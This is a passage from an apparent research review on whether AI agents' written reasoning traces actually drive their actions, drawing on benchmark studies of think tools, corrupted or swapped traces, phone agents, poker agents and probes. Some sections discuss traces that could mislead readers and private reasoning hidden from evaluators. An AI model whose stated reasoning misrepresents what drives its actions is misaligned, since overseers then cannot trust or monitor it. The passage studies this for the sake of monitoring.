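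In March 2025, Anthropic described a tool called "think" that it had tested with its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Willison points out in *The "think" tool* that the tool does nothing. The model sends it a thought, which the software adds to the log without fetching information or changing any records. Using the tool lets the model stop partway through a series of tool calls to consider what the last one returned, whereas Claude's built-in "extended thinking" took place before it began its response.

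Anthropic tested the tool on τ-bench, in which a model acts as a customer-service agent that talks to simulated customers, follows a company's policies, and uses tools to read and change a database. On airline tasks, giving Claude the tool and a prompt with examples of how to reason about customers' requests raised the success rate from 37.0% to 57.0%. Without those examples, the tool helped less, about as much as extended thinking did. On retail tasks, where the policy is easier to follow, the tool alone raised the success rate from 78.3% to 81.2%.

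The airline result suggests that what the model thinks about matters more than having somewhere to think. But Anthropic didn't test the examples without the tool, so some of the gain may have come from reading them, whether or not Claude then wrote anything down.

These scores give the chance of success on a single attempt. A company also needs to know whether an agent will handle the same request properly every time, so τ-bench's main measure is pass^k, the chance that all of *k* independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If *p₁* to *pₙ* are the chances of success on *n* tasks, then

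pass^k = (p₁ᵏ + p₂ᵏ + … + pₙᵏ) / n.

Suppose a steady agent and an erratic agent each face ten tasks. The steady agent always completes six and never the other four. The erratic agent has a 60% chance of completing each task.

| Agent | One attempt succeeds | All five succeed (pass^5) | At least one of five succeeds (pass@5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Erratic | 60% | 7.8% | 99.0% |

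These agents have the same average success rate, and the erratic one scores higher on pass@k, a common measure in other tests. A company could send the four tasks the steady agent always fails to a human, but it couldn't predict when the erratic agent would fail. Anthropic reports that the think tool's benefit persisted up to *k* = 5, so the tool must have made Claude more dependable on at least some tasks.

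The benefit was smaller on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, where a similar tool raised Claude's score by 1.6% on average, across 30 runs with the tool and 144 without. Anthropic found no improvement when a task needed only one tool call or several at once. OODA-Tool's gains were also smallest on tasks that needed several calls at once.

In a note added to the post in December 2025, Anthropic recommended extended thinking over a separate think tool in most cases, because the built-in feature had improved. A developer who adds a scaffold to a current model may be duplicating what the model already does. But the advice is about where the model reasons, and it doesn't remove the need for guidance on a difficult airline policy.

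### Training on damaged reasoning

Researchers can separate content from format more cleanly by damaging the examples that a model learns from. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long mathematics solutions written by a reasoning model. They then repeated the training with altered solutions. Some versions had wrong answers or random digits, or lacked phrases such as "wait". For others, the researchers shuffled or deleted reasoning steps, or replaced them with steps from other problems.

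| Training examples | Average score on four mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 63.1% |
| All phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

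Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning is critical and the content of individual steps matters little. Their results support the claim about structure better than the claim about content. Shuffling all the steps eliminated the gain from training, but randomizing all the digits left the model almost unable to solve problems. The researchers say they left the final write-up intact when they altered the steps, but they don't mention doing so when they randomized the digits. If the final answers were random too, the model may simply have learned to end with a random number.

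The two kinds of damage also overlap, because a step from another problem is both irrelevant and out of place. With a third of the steps shuffled, the model scored 62.3%, so mild structural damage did no more harm than heavy damage to the digits. Differences of two or three points may be noise, because one of the four tests has only 30 problems.

Wrong digits in the examples probably did little harm because the model already knew arithmetic. It had to learn when to check a result or try another approach, and a solution with wrong digits can still teach that. The model wrote its own numbers when it later solved problems, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can reach right answers from wrong numbers in its own trace.

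Longer traces alone did not improve the model's scores. The model trained on shuffled steps wrote more than the one trained on correct solutions, but did no better than the original model. More than 92% of its responses opened with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. The model trained on examples with two thirds of the steps deleted wrote nine times as many tokens as the original model and scored 3.2 points lower.

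### Traces about the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, found that completely irrelevant traces could work as well as correct ones. They trained small models, with about 380 million parameters, from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. For each square *n*, A* adds the distance travelled so far, *g(n)*, to an estimate of the distance remaining, *h(n)*:

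f(n) = g(n) + h(n).

The algorithm then explores the square with the lowest total. A trace lists each square the algorithm considers or finishes with, so a program can check every line, which it can't do with ordinary prose.

In the "swapped" training data, each maze came with its own correct path but a trace from a different maze. The researchers ran the comparison on tree-like mazes, which have no loops, and cave-like mazes, which can have them.

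| Training mazes | Traces in training | Correct paths on new mazes of the same kind | Valid traces among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-like | None | 10.0% | – |
| Tree-like | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Tree-like | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% |
| Cave-like | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Cave-like | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% |

Even a model trained on correct traces could find a correct path without writing a valid trace. In a separate test on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, only 51.8% of the correct paths came after a valid trace. Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised the cave-trained model's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of valid traces among its correct answers fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. HalluClear's reward also doesn't depend on whether a trace is true, so the share of true traces could fall in a similar way without affecting the accuracy scores.

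Extra computation could explain why swapped traces help, since the model can still work on the maze in its input while it writes about another one. But the traces may also help during training, because even a trace of the wrong maze contains thousands of examples of coordinates and neighbouring squares. A model that starts with no knowledge could learn from these how a grid works. A version with meaningless filler of the same length would help separate the two explanations, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

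The researchers emphasize consistency. When they swapped only a small share of the traces, accuracy fell, but it recovered as they swapped more. This may explain why Li and colleagues got such poor results from irrelevant steps. Their altered solutions mixed steps from many problems, whereas a swapped maze trace is still one orderly search.

The kind of task may also matter. A model can't easily do long multiplication without storing the partial results. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that removing everything except numbers and symbols from the traces for such problems had little effect on accuracy. On one set of multiplication problems, the model did even better when it stored the partial results in special tokens that a person couldn't read.

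*State over Tokens* (2025) treats the text of a trace as what carries the state of the computation forward, since a model keeps no other working memory between tokens. The words can do this without meaning what an English reader would take them to mean. A trace could therefore be essential to the model's answer and still mislead anyone who reads it.

### From puzzles to agents

These experiments use mathematics problems and mazes, where the model sees the whole problem from the start. An agent discovers its problem gradually and may have to remember a price from a page it has left. The content of a trace should matter most when it holds information the model can't get anywhere else, as in the version of OODA-Tool that hid the conversation after the Observe step.

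HalluClear's agents could still see the screenshot after writing the Observe passage, so they were closer to the maze models. Researchers could adapt the swapped-trace test by training an agent on OODA traces from other screens, each paired with the right action for the current screen. If accuracy rose as much as it did with the original traces, the improvement couldn't have come from learning to describe the screen correctly.

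An earlier paper, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024), tested irrelevant thoughts in agent prompts using AlfWorld, a text game about finding and moving household objects. A ReAct prompt for this game contains two worked examples, with thoughts between the actions. The researchers replaced the thoughts with a placebo, a general instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step. In another variation, they put all the thoughts at the start. They also tried examples from a different type of task, such as heating an object when the agent had to clean one.

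| Model (tasks completed, %) | Original prompt | Placebo thoughts | All thoughts first | Examples of another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6 | 30.0 | 46.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7 | 41.0 | 61.9 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 36.6 | 43.3 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 6.6 |

Verma and colleagues conclude that ReAct worked because the examples closely resembled the task, and that the content of the thoughts hardly mattered. The last column is strong evidence that resemblance mattered. The placebo results are less clear, because Claude, the best of the four agents, completed only 18 of 60 tasks with the placebo, down from 34. It did equally badly when the thoughts correctly explained why an action in the example had failed, so relevant thoughts didn't guarantee a good result.

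*Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), a later version of the study, adds a shopping test and more models and reaches the same conclusion. All of these models are now old, and many current ones learn to reason during training instead of copying two examples from a prompt. The placebo is still a useful control that takes few resources to run, and neither HalluClear nor OODA-Tool includes one.

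### Thinking on and off in phone agents

In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Help Mobile GUI Agent?*, Zhang, Gao and Xu (2025) tested agents on phone tasks with and without built-in thinking. They ran the same Claude 3.7 Sonnet model with thinking off and on, but for Gemini 2.0 Flash they compared two separate releases, which may differ in other ways.

| Test (%, without → with thinking) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
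|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot, agent gives a point | 6.4 → 15.0 | 53.0 → 23.3 |
| ScreenSpot, agent gives a box | 27.5 → 11.4 | 50.2 → 21.5 |
| AndroidControl, step given | 59.4 → 63.8 | 64.8 → 65.6 |
| AndroidControl, goal only | 42.4 → 43.6 | 40.8 → 42.6 |
| AndroidWorld, labelled screenshots | 55.2 → 64.7 | 35.3 → 32.8 |

The large losses came on ScreenSpot, where the agent had to work out coordinates from the image. In nearly all the tasks it newly failed there, it gave the wrong coordinates. Such errors almost disappeared on AndroidControl, where the agent also received a list of the on-screen elements and their positions. Extra text before the action seems to have made precise clicking harder, as the GUI-Libra study found with training on long traces.

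Small changes in the average can hide larger changes in which tasks succeed. On AndroidWorld with labelled screenshots, Gemini with thinking solved 12 tasks it had failed without it, but failed 14 it had solved. Claude gained 12 tasks and lost one. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that thinking has real benefits and drawbacks that cancel out. But some of the changes could be due to chance. Two runs of the erratic agent above would have different outcomes on 48% of tasks even with no change to the agent, and the study doesn't report how much the results for Gemini and Claude varied between identical runs.

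The researchers also examined 67 AndroidControl cases that Claude got right without thinking and wrong with it.

| Main reason for the new failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| The action was reasonable but differed from the recorded one | 32 |
| The agent saw one screen and couldn't check earlier ones | 10 |
| The instruction was unclear | 8 |
| The agent misunderstood the screen | 7 |
| The reasoning was right but the action didn't match it | 6 |
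| Other errors | 4 |

In 50 of the 67 cases, the problem was mainly with the test. An agent that thinks may go back to confirm that an earlier step worked, which is sensible on a real phone but counts as an error on a recording. This supports testing OODA agents on live tasks, where Claude's gains from thinking were also larger.

In one of the study's examples, free-form reasoning closely resembled an OODA trace. When asked to change a spam filter in the chat app Discord, Gemini's thinking model restated the task, described the screen, worked out which element was relevant and chose an action, then reviewed the choice before answering. It had not been asked to follow these stages. If a model already reasons in this order, adding four headings may make the trace easier to search without improving the action.

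Thinking made Claude's output between 3.11 and 14.78 times as long, depending on the test and setup. But length alone doesn't show whether the thinking was useful. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 was more prone to needless deliberation than Claude 3.7, although Claude wrote longer thoughts on most of the tasks. It also describes reasoning models that deliberated so much that they failed to check their surroundings.

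### What the test setup lets a model keep

With a frontier model, what the surrounding software preserves between steps can matter more than how long the model thinks at each step. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark uses unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules and goals by playing. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, lists GPT-6.2 at 100% in November 2026 in its *Results* table, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

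ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups. In the standard setup, the model chooses which notes to keep as it plays. The adapted setup preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue from it. ARC Prize ran the earlier GPT-6 Astra on both setups, with different amounts of thinking.

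| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Raising thinking effort above low helped a great deal in the standard setup but hardly at all in the adapted one. The adapted setup also used 49% fewer tokens on the games the model solved in both setups, so extra tokens can't explain its advantage.

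OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) suggests why. The official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and using compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while producing about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for GPT-6 Astra show an even larger gap between setups.

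It is less clear how much of the gap comes from keeping the reasoning, because both comparisons changed two things at once. With reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. If that setting leaves no private reasoning to preserve, nearly all of that gain must come from how the adapted setup handles the rest of the conversation.

In the standard setup, where the model has to keep its own state in notes, GPT-6 Astra developed a compact notation for each game. For example, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" records the player's position, what it is carrying and which way it faces. This notation resembles OODA-Tool's typed fields more than an Observe passage written in sentences, although nobody gave the model a format. ARC Prize can read these notes. The adapted setup scored higher, but it carries forward private reasoning that outside evaluators such as ARC Prize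 can't see or check.

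## Two attempts to locate the break between reasoning and action

Evaluators who can read an agent's reasoning still need to know whether its actions follow from it. An agent may draw the wrong conclusion from its own reasoning, or reach the right conclusion and then do something else. Two studies tried to find out which failure is more common, and their results were nearly opposite. In one, phone agents' reasoning was usually better than their actions. In the other, poker-playing agents almost always carried out the decisions they had written down, but some of those decisions contradicted the reasoning above them. Neither study used OODA traces, though some of the poker agents had to fill in labelled lines that resemble them.

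### Right reasoning, wrong tap

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, scored each step of a recorded phone task twice. Exact match is the usual score, which asks whether the agent's action *a* matched the recorded action *a\** in both type and details. Ground-truth alignment asks the same about the reasoning. If *c* is the trace and *f(c)* is the action it implies, the two tests are

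exact match: a = a\*

ground-truth alignment: f(c) = a\*.

A step can pass both tests, only one, or neither. Three of the examples below come from UI-TARS-1.5, one of the models that HalluClear later trained. The example of an execution gap comes from *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, whose agent made this kind of error on a computer screen.

| | Action right | Action wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning right | **Ideal:** The agent plans to add a product to the cart and taps the option for it. | **Execution gap:** The agent chooses the right menu item, but its click lands slightly off and misses. |
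| Reasoning wrong | **Reasoning gap:** Looking for podcasts in a news app, the agent plans to tap the back button on the screen. It uses the phone's back command instead, as in the recording. | **Both wrong:** Looking for a shop's best-rated table lamp, the agent plans to close a discount pop-up and taps to do so. The recorded action is a tap elsewhere. |

The two examples in the bottom row are hardly serious errors. Closing a pop-up before browsing is sensible, and either way of going back would probably have worked. Both scores depend on a single recorded action, so a reasonable alternative can be counted as an error, as it can in HalluClear's accuracy scores.

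Dong and colleagues tested six agents on three collections of recorded steps: AITZ, CAGUI (which uses Chinese apps) and AndroidControl, where the agents received only the goal. Each cell shows the execution gap, then the reasoning gap.

| Execution gap / reasoning gap (% of steps) | AITZ | CAGUI | AndroidControl |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 3.51 / 9.38 | 2.28 / 8.13 | 8.68 / 3.41 |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 7.73 / 9.44 | 9.08 / 2.57 | 9.18 / 2.45 |
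| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 8.48 / 10.57 | 10.35 / 2.44 | 9.15 / 2.85 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 11.85 / 4.69 | 15.32 / 2.06 | 5.53 / 5.41 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 10.29 / 5.12 | 21.75 / 2.88 | 12.31 / 4.74 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 12.19 / 5.76 | 18.29 / 2.64 | 10.43 / 6.18 |

The execution gap was larger, meaning that reasoning scored higher than action, in 14 of the 18 combinations. Dong and colleagues conclude that agents usually work out what to do and then have trouble doing it.

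In the other four combinations, agents more often took the correct action after reasoning that implied a different one than took a wrong action after correct reasoning. UI-TARS-7B-DPO took the recorded action on 65.95% of AITZ steps, but on about one in six of those steps its trace implied a different action. Dong and colleagues suggest that such agents learned shortcuts from screens to actions during supervised fine-tuning and came to ignore their written reasoning. They would then resemble the shopping agent that compares prices in its trace but buys whichever kettle has the badge. However, the study didn't test for shortcuts directly, and the back-button example shows that a reasoning gap can also be a trivial difference in method.

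Larger models didn't clearly solve the problem. Dong and colleagues compared UI-TARS models with 2, 7 and 72 billion parameters on AndroidControl. They report that both gaps shrank steadily with size, but that the execution gap stayed above 10% even at 72 billion. This seems inconsistent with their own table, where the 7-billion-parameter versions already have execution gaps just above 9%. Going from 7 to 32 billion parameters narrowed GUI-Owl's execution gap on two collections but widened it on AITZ.

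### An evaluator that sees the screen

Deciding which action a trace implies requires interpreting ordinary prose. Dong and colleagues used AgentCPM-GUI-8B, one of the six agents in the study, to do this. It predicted an action from the trace, the screenshot and the history. They included the screenshot because a trace may refer to "the confirm button below", which can't be turned into a tap without seeing the screen.

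But an evaluator that sees the screen can also work out the right action without relying on the trace. Suppose a page has two buttons, "Cancel" and "Confirm", and an agent writes only that it will choose the option that moves the task forward. The evaluator taps "Confirm" because that is usually the next step. If the agent tapped "Cancel", the study records correct reasoning and failed execution, although the trace never identified a button.

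The results fit this worry. The three largest execution gaps are all on CAGUI, where AgentCPM took the recorded action on 91.21% of steps when working alone and GUI-Owl-7B did so on 61.00%. When AgentCPM read GUI-Owl's traces and chose the actions, the figure was 79.87%. Dong and colleagues think that GUI-Owl reasoned well but struggled to apply its reasoning to unfamiliar screens. But AgentCPM had trained on Chinese apps, so it may have filled in what the traces left out. Even when a trace names the right button, the gap partly measures which model is better at finding it.

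AgentCPM also evaluated its own traces, and on CAGUI it scored lower working from them (85.35%) than it had originally. In the paper's formula, the evaluator doesn't receive the user's instruction, so some of AgentCPM's reasoning gaps may come from traces that omitted a detail of the request rather than traces that contradicted the action.

The researchers checked the evaluator against human judgement on 1,800 sampled traces. Two annotators labelled each trace, and the researchers kept the 1,431 on which both gave the same definite answer. The evaluator agreed with the annotators on 77.36% to 93.83% of these traces, depending on the model and collection. For GUI-Owl-7B on CAGUI, it misjudged 21.11% of the checked traces, close to the 21.75% execution gap it was used to measure. Those errors could have raised or lowered the measured gap, so they don't prove that it is too large. But the annotators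 could see the correct tap highlighted on the screen, so they too might have read vague traces generously.

The study reports no control in which the evaluator saw the same screens without the traces, or with traces from other screens. In cases where the evaluator could still find the recorded action under those conditions, its success would be weak evidence about the agent's reasoning. The study offers reasonable evidence of a gap in execution, but the size of the gap is uncertain, particularly on CAGUI.

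### Checking each step at a poker table

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, chose a setting in which a program can check the reasoning line by line. Language models played Texas Hold'em against each other in a simulator. At each turn, a player could compare two numbers. Equity is the estimated chance of winning the hand, and pot odds are the cost of calling as a share of the pot after the call:

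pot odds = call / (pot + call).

If the pot holds 15 chips and calling costs 10, the pot odds are 10/25, or 0.40, so a call gains chips on average only if the player wins more than 40% of the time.

For the main test, Wang prompted each agent to write four labelled lines (its equity, its pot odds, a rule and its decision), followed by a command for the simulator. The prompt supplied the rule, which was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call.

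A program could then check each step separately. It compared the agent's equity with an estimate from 500 simulated deals, the decision with the result of applying the rule to the agent's own numbers, and the command with the decision.

The last comparison found almost no mismatches when the program read the decision from its labelled line. Wang also tried inferring the decision from the agents' free text by searching for phrases such as "should raise" and taking the last match.

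| Command contradicts the decision | Decision inferred from free text | Decision read from its own line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | – | 1.4% |

Players often mention options that they then reject, and the phrase search picked up the wrong one. It also found no decision in about half of Haiku's responses. A researcher who used only this method would have concluded that Haiku acts against its own decisions a quarter of the time. Wang applies the warning only to this kind of text search, not to studies that alter a model's input or reasoning. Dong and colleagues' evaluator interprets text much better than a phrase search, but it too has to infer a conclusion that the agent never wrote in a fixed form.

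### Decisions that break the rule

The step before the command was less reliable. Haiku filled in all the lines for 1,928 decisions, and 62.1% of those decisions matched the rule's recommendation based on the simulated equity. Wang grouped the mistakes by source where the program could interpret them.

| Source of the mistake | Claude Haiku 4.5 (653 mistakes) | DeepSeek-Reasoner (466 mistakes) |
|---|---|---|
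| Equity wrong by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Decision contradicts the rule and the agent's own numbers | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Close to a threshold | 28.8% | 40.1% |

In one of the contradictory cases, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The rule it had just copied out requires a raise, but it decided to call, citing "marginal strength against multiple opponents". Such cases made up 11.3% of Haiku's decisions and 3.1% of DeepSeek's.

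Of Haiku's 218 contradictions, 99.5% were more cautious than the rule. Wang argues that a model that couldn't compare two numbers would err in both directions, so something must bias it towards caution. That is plausible, but the rule also makes a lopsided result likely. When nobody has bet, calling costs nothing, so the pot odds are zero and the rule requires a raise with almost any hand. A player who sensibly checks (stays in without betting) then counts as breaking the rule through caution. Since no choice is bolder than a raise, any other choice counts as too cautious when the rule requires one.

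Wang chose the rule as a simple fixed reference and doesn't present it as ideal poker. Haiku presumably learned a good deal about poker in training and may have relied on its own judgement instead of the crude formula in the prompt. If so, the break lies between the rule it was told to copy and a decision it reached in some other way. Its remark about marginal strength doesn't show whether this happened, because Haiku wrote it after the decision and could have been justifying that choice.

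A second experiment supports the idea that Haiku could follow the rule. Wang added an instruction to apply it mechanically, without caveats, and to raise even with a weak-looking hand if the numbers required it. Contradictions fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. The new prompt both banned hedging and made clear that the rule was binding, so we can't tell which change helped.

DeepSeek's low rate also has an alternative explanation. The model reasons at length in a separate field before it writes the four lines, so the lines are closer to a summary of finished reasoning than to the reasoning itself. Wang's program checked only those lines. The analysis also excludes the 38% of DeepSeek's responses that ended without a usable decision line.

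### Tapping a screen and naming a choice

Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from differences in what counts as acting. A poker agent that has written "call" in its reasoning only has to repeat the word in its command, but a phone agent that has decided to tap "Confirm" still has to turn the button's position into coordinates. This is much harder for language models, as the phone tests with thinking on and off also showed.

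The studies also tested for different things. Dong and colleagues count a trace as correct if it ends in the right action, whatever reasoning led to it, so their method can't detect a conclusion that contradicts the steps before it, which is the break that Wang found.

None of these agents wrote OODA traces, but their errors correspond roughly to the hand-offs between Boyd's stages.

| Nearest OODA hand-off | Error | How often |
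|---|---|---|
| Observe to Orient | Haiku misjudges its equity by more than 0.15 | 31.2% of decisions |
| Orient to Decide | Haiku's decision contradicts the rule and its own numbers | 11.3% of decisions |
| Decide to Act, by naming a choice | Haiku's command contradicts its decision | 0.7% of decisions |
| Decide to Act, by tapping a screen | GUI-Owl-7B's trace implies the recorded action, but it does something else | 12.31% of AndroidControl steps |

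Calling a tool falls somewhere between the last two. Choosing the tool is like naming "call", but filling in its arguments takes more precision. In the OODA-Tool study, for example, the direct agent picked the right museum but passed the wrong identifier.

*Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* gives separate evidence that clicking is a distinct problem from reasoning. Its judge model recorded a missed click only if the agent's reasoning had named the right target. Missed clicks occurred in 70.0% of cases on WebForge, where the pages have many small targets, and 27.5% on OSWorld. Each case is a whole task of up to 50 steps, so these rates aren't comparable with Dong and colleagues' per-step rates.

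The paper also shows that a change can help one step and hurt another. Giving the OSWorld agent screenshots from earlier tasks reduced failures of understanding or planning from 82.6% to 75.0%, but raised missed clicks to 36.1%. Better Observe and Orient passages might likewise fail to improve an agent's click accuracy. HalluClear improved click accuracy on still screens, but it didn't distinguish choosing the wrong element from missing the right one.

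### Mismatches in software repair

Agents that repair software act by writing commands and code, so we would expect their actions to match their thoughts more often than phone agents' taps do. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) found this pattern in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*. They collected 40 trajectories from each of three agents, 2,822 steps in all, and labelled by hand how each thought related to the action that followed. The action did not match the thought in 1.4% of RepairAgent's steps, 3.2% of OpenHands's and 3.7% of AutoCodeRover's.

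Even a rare mismatch between reasoning and action can waste many steps. While fixing the bug Compress_13, RepairAgent found a plausible fix and planned to refine it, but submitted an empty one. The correct patch was available at step 6, but the agent lost track of what had worked and continued until step 38.

Mismatches were more common in runs that failed.

| Thought and action don't match (% of steps) | Successful runs | Failed runs |
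|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| OpenHands | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| AutoCodeRover | 0.0 | 4.8 |

Bouzenia and Pradel also report that only 1 of RepairAgent's 10 successful runs contained a mismatch, compared with 12 of its 30 failures. Much of that difference could come from length, since the failed runs averaged 40 steps and the successful ones 22. If every step had the same 1.4% chance of a mismatch, 43% of 40-step runs and 27% of 22-step runs would contain at least one. AutoCodeRover's perfect score is based on only ten short runs, with about 60 steps in total. The researchers say that their analysis shows associations, not causes, and a hard bug could cause both mismatches and failure.

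RepairAgent's successful and failed runs differ more at an earlier point in the loop. The result of one action had little or no effect on the next action in 0.9% of cases in successful runs and 6.5% in failed ones. In OODA terms, the agent acted without taking in its latest observation. A check that only compared thoughts with actions would miss this, because an agent can ignore a failed test when it writes its next thought and then act exactly as it planned.

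These agents are old, and RepairAgent ran on GPT-3.5. Bouzenia and Pradel expect newer reasoning models to make fewer such errors because these models review their own work, and recommend that developers add an explicit check that each action matches its thought.

### Auditing the reasoning before acting

*Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes SAVER, a check on the reasoning itself. Before the agent commits to a conclusion, an auditor examines each step of the agent's reasoning for missing assumptions, unmet preconditions, unjustified inferences, circular arguments, contradictions and overgeneralizations.

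The model first answers the question in four different styles, for instance by starting from the evidence or from its assumptions. SAVER selects two answers whose reasoning differs in structure, so that the auditor doesn't check the same mistake twice. For each fault, the auditor records where it occurs and what would count as fixing it. The model then rewrites only the faulty steps, and the auditor checks again, for up to ten rounds.

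One question was about the seating capacity of an arena. One draft answer gave 3,700, a guess based on a range of 3,500 to 4,000. The auditor flagged this as an unjustified inference, and the model replaced the guess with a figure from a source it could cite.

The audit made Llama 3.1 8B's reasoning look much better on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document, but did not improve its accuracy.

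| Method | Exactly correct answers | Faults per trace | Traces without faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 38.3% | 1.98 | 24.89% |
| Debate between several agents | 43.1% | 1.33 | 36.74% |
| SAVER | 43.7% | 0.37 | 81.36% |
| SAVER without the audit | 43.8% | 1.37 | 42.65% |
| SAVER without the repairs | 44.0% | 1.56 | 33.68% |

SAVER's accuracy was 5.4 points higher than that of ordinary reasoning, but it did as well without the audit or without the repairs. The gain must therefore come from something else, probably from having several answers to choose between. The same pattern appeared on a second set of questions.

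The drop in faults is harder to interpret, because Yuan and colleagues counted faults with the same auditing protocol that had guided the repairs. A model that rewrites its reasoning until it passes an audit will score well on that audit. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, tested an auditor against known answers. They inserted hallucinated thoughts into correct trajectories and had a model compare each thought with a running record of the tools used, their inputs and their outputs. A thought counted as hallucinated if that record didn't support it, even if the model knew the fact from training. Five models classified between 93.8% and 96.0% of steps correctly. The test shows that a model can do this kind of checking, though errors that agents make on their own may be harder to spot than inserted ones.

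SAVER uses "faithful" to mean well supported, which isn't the sense used here. A shopping agent's price comparison could pass all six checks even if a badge determined what it bought. Yuan and colleagues also tested only question answering, where the model does nothing after reaching a conclusion except give its answer. This kind of audit might have caught Haiku's decision to call with an equity of 0.42, but an ordinary program can catch that too because the rule is explicit. The audit wouldn't help a phone agent that correctly decides to tap "Confirm" but misses the button.

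### When agreement is not influence

A poker agent that writes "call" and then calls may not have acted because of what it wrote. It may have settled on calling as soon as it processed its cards, and produced both the line and the command from that choice. The same caution applies to the low rate at which OODA-Tool's actions contradicted its recorded state. Wang's 0.7% means that a reader can predict Haiku's command from its decision line, which is useful for monitoring, but it doesn't show that the line determined the command. This also applies to steps in Dong and colleagues' "ideal" cell.

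Disagreement between a trace and an action is also weak evidence that the trace had no influence. A phone agent that plans to tap "Confirm" and misses the button by a few pixels was probably guided by its plan.

Settling the question requires an intervention, such as editing the decision line before the model writes its command. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) and *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) report such experiments, in which models tended to act on reasoning transplanted from a different situation.

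## When the decision forms: a grid-world test of an agent's reasoning

Transplanting a trace can show whether the text changes what an agent does, but not when the agent settled on its choice or what it had understood about its situation by then. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, published in October 2026, Ayse Sila Okcu and colleagues studied all three in a small maze. Their agent typically settled on a move about halfway through its trace, hundreds of tokens before it stated the move as its conclusion. The transplants showed that the text still affected what the agent did.

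The agent reasoned in free form and had no OODA training, so this is evidence about written reasoning in general.

### A maze with a key and a door

The agent, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, had to cross a 9-by-9 grid, picking up a key on the way to a goal behind a locked door. At each step, it received the whole grid as text and was told whether it held the key, but it had no record of earlier steps. It wrote a reasoning trace, then moved left, right, up or down. Okcu and colleagues recorded 200 trajectories containing 3,194 decisions. For comparison, they also made the model choose a move at each step before writing any reasoning.

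To estimate what the agent believed about its situation, the researchers trained probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations and predicts some fact from them, such as which square the agent is on. One set of probes read the last three tokens of the prompt, and another read the last three tokens of the trace. These are their results on states that they had not seen in training:

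| Fact the probe had to read | Correct before reasoning | Correct after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent holds the key | 100.0% | 89.5% |
| Whether the door is open | 100.0% | 88.6% |
| The agent's exact square | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| The agent's square, to within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% |

Guessing among the 39 open squares would find the exact one 2.6% of the time, so the probes still recovered some information about the agent's position after reasoning, but much less than before. This drop doesn't mean the agent had lost track of where it was, because the grid was still in its input and the last few tokens of a trace mainly have to produce a move. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had already found a similar trade-off in the same model in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. After reasoning, their probes decoded the map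 of the grid less accurately but identified the agent's next move correctly 66.5% of the time, up from 41.5%.

### Splitting the regret

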